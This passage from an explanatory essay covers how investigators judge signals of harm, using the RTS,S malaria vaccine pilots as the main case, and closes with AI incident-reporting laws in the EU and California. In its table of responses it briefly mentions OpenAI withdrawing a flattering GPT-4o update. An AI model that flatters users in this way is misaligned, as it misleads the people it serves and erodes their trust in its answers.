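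Bias is a bigger concern outside randomised trials. Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme*, explain how ordinary reports of suspected reactions could have misled people about the vaccine's safety. Children receive most RTS,S doses at ages when they get no other vaccine. If a child gets meningitis soon after a dose, a nurse may report it as a possible reaction. If a child of the same age gets meningitis in a district without RTS,S, nobody files a report because the child has had no recent injection. Comparing the two districts' reports would then suggest that the vaccine causes meningitis even if it doesn't.

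If a randomised trial finds a difference that error, chance and bias can't explain, the intervention caused it. With weaker evidence, investigators also look at timing, dose and biological mechanism. For example, RTS,S caused some seizures, which were more common in the two or three days after an injection, when the vaccine often causes fever. The meningitis and cerebral malaria cases, by contrast, occurred throughout four years of follow-up. According to Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), WHO also doubted that the vaccine caused the meningitis because the cases occurred at only two sites and were of different types. These are good reasons for doubt, though the lack of a pattern in timing is weak evidence on its own, since the dengue vaccine's harm peaked as late as the third year.

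### What a second sample adds

Suppose that an intervention really worsens two of 50 outcomes, and that each test has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Analysts can expect to flag 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real harms and 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 harmless outcomes. Only 40% of the flags are real. If they test the flagged outcomes again in a second, independent sample, the numbers become

| | Real harms flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
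|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 1.6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Both samples | 1.28 | 0.12 | 91% |

The second test removes 95% of the false alarms but only a fifth of the real harms. Requiring both tests does lower the chance of detecting any one real harm from 80% to 64%, so a signal that fails the second test may still be real. How likely this is depends on the power of the second test:

| Power of the second test | Chance that an unconfirmed signal is real |
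|---|---|
| 30% | 33% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 7% |

If a second study with 30% power finds nothing, the chance that the harm is real only falls from 40% to 33%. A company that wanted to dismiss a signal could run a small study and announce that the study had failed to confirm the harm.

The calculation is also valid only if false alarms arise by chance alone. If both studies compare cautious people with careless ones, the same bias can produce a false result in both. A second study is more useful if it has a different design, for example if it randomises people and the first did not.

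### The malaria vaccine pilots

WHO asked for pilot programmes to test the three signals and find out whether health services could deliver four doses and whether the vaccine saved lives. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided their pilot regions into 158 areas, each with about 4,000 births a year. They randomly chose half the areas to introduce RTS,S in 2019, while the others waited. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports the results up to April 2021, by which time 652,673 children had received at least one dose.

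Eighteen hospitals received extra training and supplies for taking spinal fluid, and tested children for meningitis and cerebral malaria. Hospital records could not answer the question about girls, because many severely ill children die at home and families may be quicker to take a boy to hospital than a girl. A network of local reporters therefore recorded deaths in the villages.

The researchers compared areas rather than vaccinated and unvaccinated children, whose families may differ in many ways. They calculated

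(events in eligible children ÷ events in other children, in vaccine areas) / (the same ratio in comparison areas).

The other children were too old or too young for the vaccine. An area with more families or better reporting should record more deaths in both groups, so dividing one group's deaths by the other's removes much of the difference between areas.

Comparing whole areas also dilutes any harm, because some eligible children don't get the vaccine. If the vaccine multiplies a risk by *r* and a share *c* of eligible children receive it, the risk in the area rises only by a factor of 1 + *c*(*r* − 1). The table shows roughly what the pilots should have found if the trial's signals were real and 60% of eligible children were vaccinated:

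| Signal | Ratio in the trial | Expected in the pilots | Found after two years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 10.5 | 6.7 | 0.63 (0.22–1.79) |
| Cerebral malaria | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.03 (0.61–1.74) |
| Effect on girls' deaths relative to boys' | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) |

The results for meningitis and girls' deaths rule out harms as large as those in the trial. The interval for cerebral malaria just includes the expected ratio, and Asante and colleagues, who estimated the dilution more carefully, also say they could not exclude it. As a negative control, they used hospital admissions that the vaccine was unlikely to affect, which were about equally common in the two sets of areas (ratio 1.04, interval 0.93 to 1.17).

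Smaller harms remained possible. The ratio for deaths among girls was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.07. At 60% coverage, the upper limit would mean a 12% higher risk of death for a vaccinated girl, much less than the 91% increase in the trial. *RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2023), a critical commentary, argued that the pilots had not ruled out higher mortality among vaccinated girls than boys. It also objected that WHO had assessed deaths after two years instead of the planned four. The plan allowed WHO to recommend the vaccine at two years if the signals had not recurred and the data on severe malaria and deaths looked favourable. However, the main analysis of deaths was not due until the end.

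That analysis appeared in 2026. CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* gives the death counts, excluding injuries. In the vaccine areas, 5,576 eligible and 7,534 ineligible children died, compared with 6,152 and 7,044 in the other areas. The raw double ratio is 0.85, and the published estimate is 0.87 (interval 0.77 to 0.97). The reduction was similar in girls and boys. *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* (Joi, 2026) reports no evidence of any of the three signals. Joi wrote it for Gavi, a vaccine funder that helped pay for the research. The longer follow-up resolves the objection about timing, and the overall reduction in girls' deaths makes it hard to call the vaccine dangerous for girls.

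*Safety of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Haine, Oneko and colleagues, 2025), a separate study funded by GSK, the vaccine's manufacturer, shows why the size of the second sample matters. It followed 44,912 children for up to a year after the third dose and found no evidence of more meningitis in vaccinated children. But it recorded only two confirmed cases, one in each group, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.06 to 15.34, which includes the tenfold increase seen in the original trial. Deaths were far more common, so the data on them are more informative. The death rate was slightly lower in vaccinated children (660 per 100,000 per year, compared with 725), with similar rates for boys and girls.

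### What the delay cost

Works in Progress argues that the extra studies held back a vaccine that children urgently needed. The pilots took four years to set up because researchers had to raise money and hire staff. GSK's Lode Schuerman recalls that the company had to put "the whole manufacturing side" on hold.

Gavi cites an estimate that RTS,S could prevent 24,000 child deaths a year if supply reached 30 million doses. Over six years that would be 144,000 deaths, which is an upper limit on the number caused by the delay. Factories could not have produced 30 million doses in the first year, and even after the 2021 recommendation Asante and colleagues expected shortages to last for years. WHO would also have wanted some of the same research even if the signals had never appeared.

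In 2015 nobody could be sure that the vaccine saved lives. Among boys and girls combined, 2.1% of the children given RTS,S in the trial died, compared with 1.7% of the control group. The risk ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval of about 0.97 to 1.58, so the vaccine might have slightly reduced deaths or increased them by more than half. A large benefit looked plausible because malaria kills so many children, but it had also once looked plausible that suppressing premature heartbeats would improve survival, and some of the drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

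### Choosing a response

Investigators rarely have to choose between ignoring a signal and withdrawing the product. The main options suit different circumstances:

| Response | What favours it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and watch | The signal is weak and stopping would lose a large benefit | RTS,S in the pilot areas |
| Warn | People can weigh the risk themselves or recognise early symptoms | The boxed warning on menopause hormones |
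| Restrict | A test or known trait identifies the people at risk | The dengue vaccine, after 2017 |
| Change the intervention | One feature causes the harm and isn't essential | Separate injections in place of the combined measles and chickenpox vaccine |
| Withdraw | The harm is grave and people have a good alternative | Rofecoxib, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update |

Keeping a product does more good than harm on average if *p* × *H* is less than *B*, where *p* is the probability that the signal is real, *H* is the harm if it is, and *B* is the benefit. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths a year per 10,000 users, and a signal suggests that it also causes 15. If the signal has a 40% chance of being real, the expected harm is 6 deaths, so doctors should keep using the drug while researchers test the signal. If a second sample raises the chance to 91%, the expected harm is almost 14 deaths,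 and doctors should stop. If another drug prevents the same deaths without the suspected harm, patients lose little by switching, and even a 10% chance may be enough to justify withdrawing the first drug.

Deaths are easy to add up, but most decisions involve different kinds of benefit and harm. The hormone trials' global index was one attempt to combine them.

The evidence needed before acting on a signal of harm depends partly on whether the harm and the response can be reversed. If a drug causes a rash that clears up when people stop taking it, waiting six months for better evidence does little lasting damage, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine dose. Some responses are also easy to undo. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day and could have reissued the new one just as quickly if the alarm had proved false. A vaccine maker that closes its production line may need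 years to restart it. It is therefore reasonable to pause a software release on much weaker evidence than would justify abandoning a vaccine.

Restricting an intervention to people not at risk of the harm keeps most of the benefit when those at risk are easy to identify. The RTS,S malaria vaccine could easily have been restricted by sex. Vaccinating only boys would have protected girls if the signal was real, but later results suggest that it would have left girls to die of malaria without preventing any harm from the vaccine.

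People can disagree about when a suspected harm deserves a warning, even though a warning seems like an easy compromise. Doshi (2020), in *WHO's malaria vaccine study represents a "serious breach of international ethical standards"*, found that WHO's training material for the pilots mentioned meningitis and cerebral malaria but not deaths among girls. WHO told him that the evidence was too weak to call this even a potential risk. Anders Björkman, a malaria researcher, replied that a risk doesn't need proof to be a potential one. Parents also weren't told that their children were part of a study, which the bioethicist Charles Weijer considered a serious ethical breach. WHO regarded the pilots as a routine vaccine introduction, in which parents consent by bringing a child to the clinic and are free to refuse. If a pilot is meant to find out whether a vaccine increases deaths among girls, it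 is hard to justify not telling parents about that possibility.

### Who should have to prove what

These choices reflect a dispute about the burden of proof. Klein and colleagues wanted researchers to determine whether RTS,S increased deaths among girls before countries added it to their routine schedules. They pointed to a measles vaccine given in unusually high doses in the 1980s. Health authorities withdrew it after girls who received it, but not boys, died at twice the expected rate. Peter Aaby, who co-wrote the editorial, later led research that linked the extra deaths to girls who had received a different vaccine afterwards. On this view, it was not enough to suggest that the same pattern with RTS,S could be due to chance.

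The best argument for acting early is that people can't correct this kind of mistake from ordinary experience. Children in these regions often die of infections, so neither a parent nor a doctor could tell that a vaccine had contributed to a particular death. If health authorities don't look for the harm, it can continue for decades. Discovering it many years later could also damage trust in safe vaccines. Christine Stabell Benn, who also co-wrote the editorial, warned in Doshi's article of "a disaster for public trust" if parents learned that their children had unknowingly taken part in a huge experiment.

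Works in Progress makes the opposite case, listing heightened and shifting regulatory requirements among the reasons the vaccine took so long. Schellenberg and colleagues add that misleading reports could lead authorities to withdraw "a life-saving intervention". A child who dies of malaria while a vaccine waits for approval is as much a victim of the decision as one who dies of a side effect, but her death will not appear in any safety report. In the earlier example, 60% of first flags were false, so a regulator that withdrew a product after every first flag would be wrong more often than right. Its mistakes would do the most harm when they removed the products that save the most lives.

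The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A manufacturer has little reason to run a study that might embarrass it if critics have to prove harm, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for almost four years after the VIGOR trial. If manufacturers instead have to disprove every signal, they can use a profitable drug's earnings to pay for the studies, but GSK had promised to sell RTS,S, a vaccine for poor countries, without profit.

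The pilots partly satisfied both sides. Hundreds of thousands of children received the vaccine while the comparison areas supplied the evidence, so WHO could test the signals without withholding the vaccine from everyone. The results favour the vaccine, but this doesn't mean that WHO was wrong to test it, given what the trial had shown by 2015. The delay in starting is harder to defend. The pilots took about four years to set up, while the first analysis needed only about two years of data. If funders had committed the money when the signals appeared, WHO could have had much the same evidence several years earlier.

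### Who must report harm from AI systems

Some laws now require AI companies to report harm from systems already in use. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

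Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general assistant isn't automatically high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for some incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

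California's Senate Bill 243 regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to have such procedures but not to file regular reports of harm.

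These duties would probably miss a harm that no single incident reveals. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious injury to health or certain other kinds of damage. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's users would have a mental health crisis in a given year anyway, and a new version raises the number to 1,200. The 1,200 cases might all look alike. The company might then find no likely link between its product and any one case, and report nothing, although the product had caused 200 crises.

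California's annual count, by contrast, covers many users, but the number of referrals can rise because the chatbot has more users, has become better at detecting distress or is making people worse. The number would also fall if the chatbot stopped detecting suicidal users.

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closer to what is needed because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their use, which could reveal a pattern across many people. But it doesn't require a comparison group, and without one a provider that saw 1,200 crises couldn't reliably tell that it should have expected 1,000.
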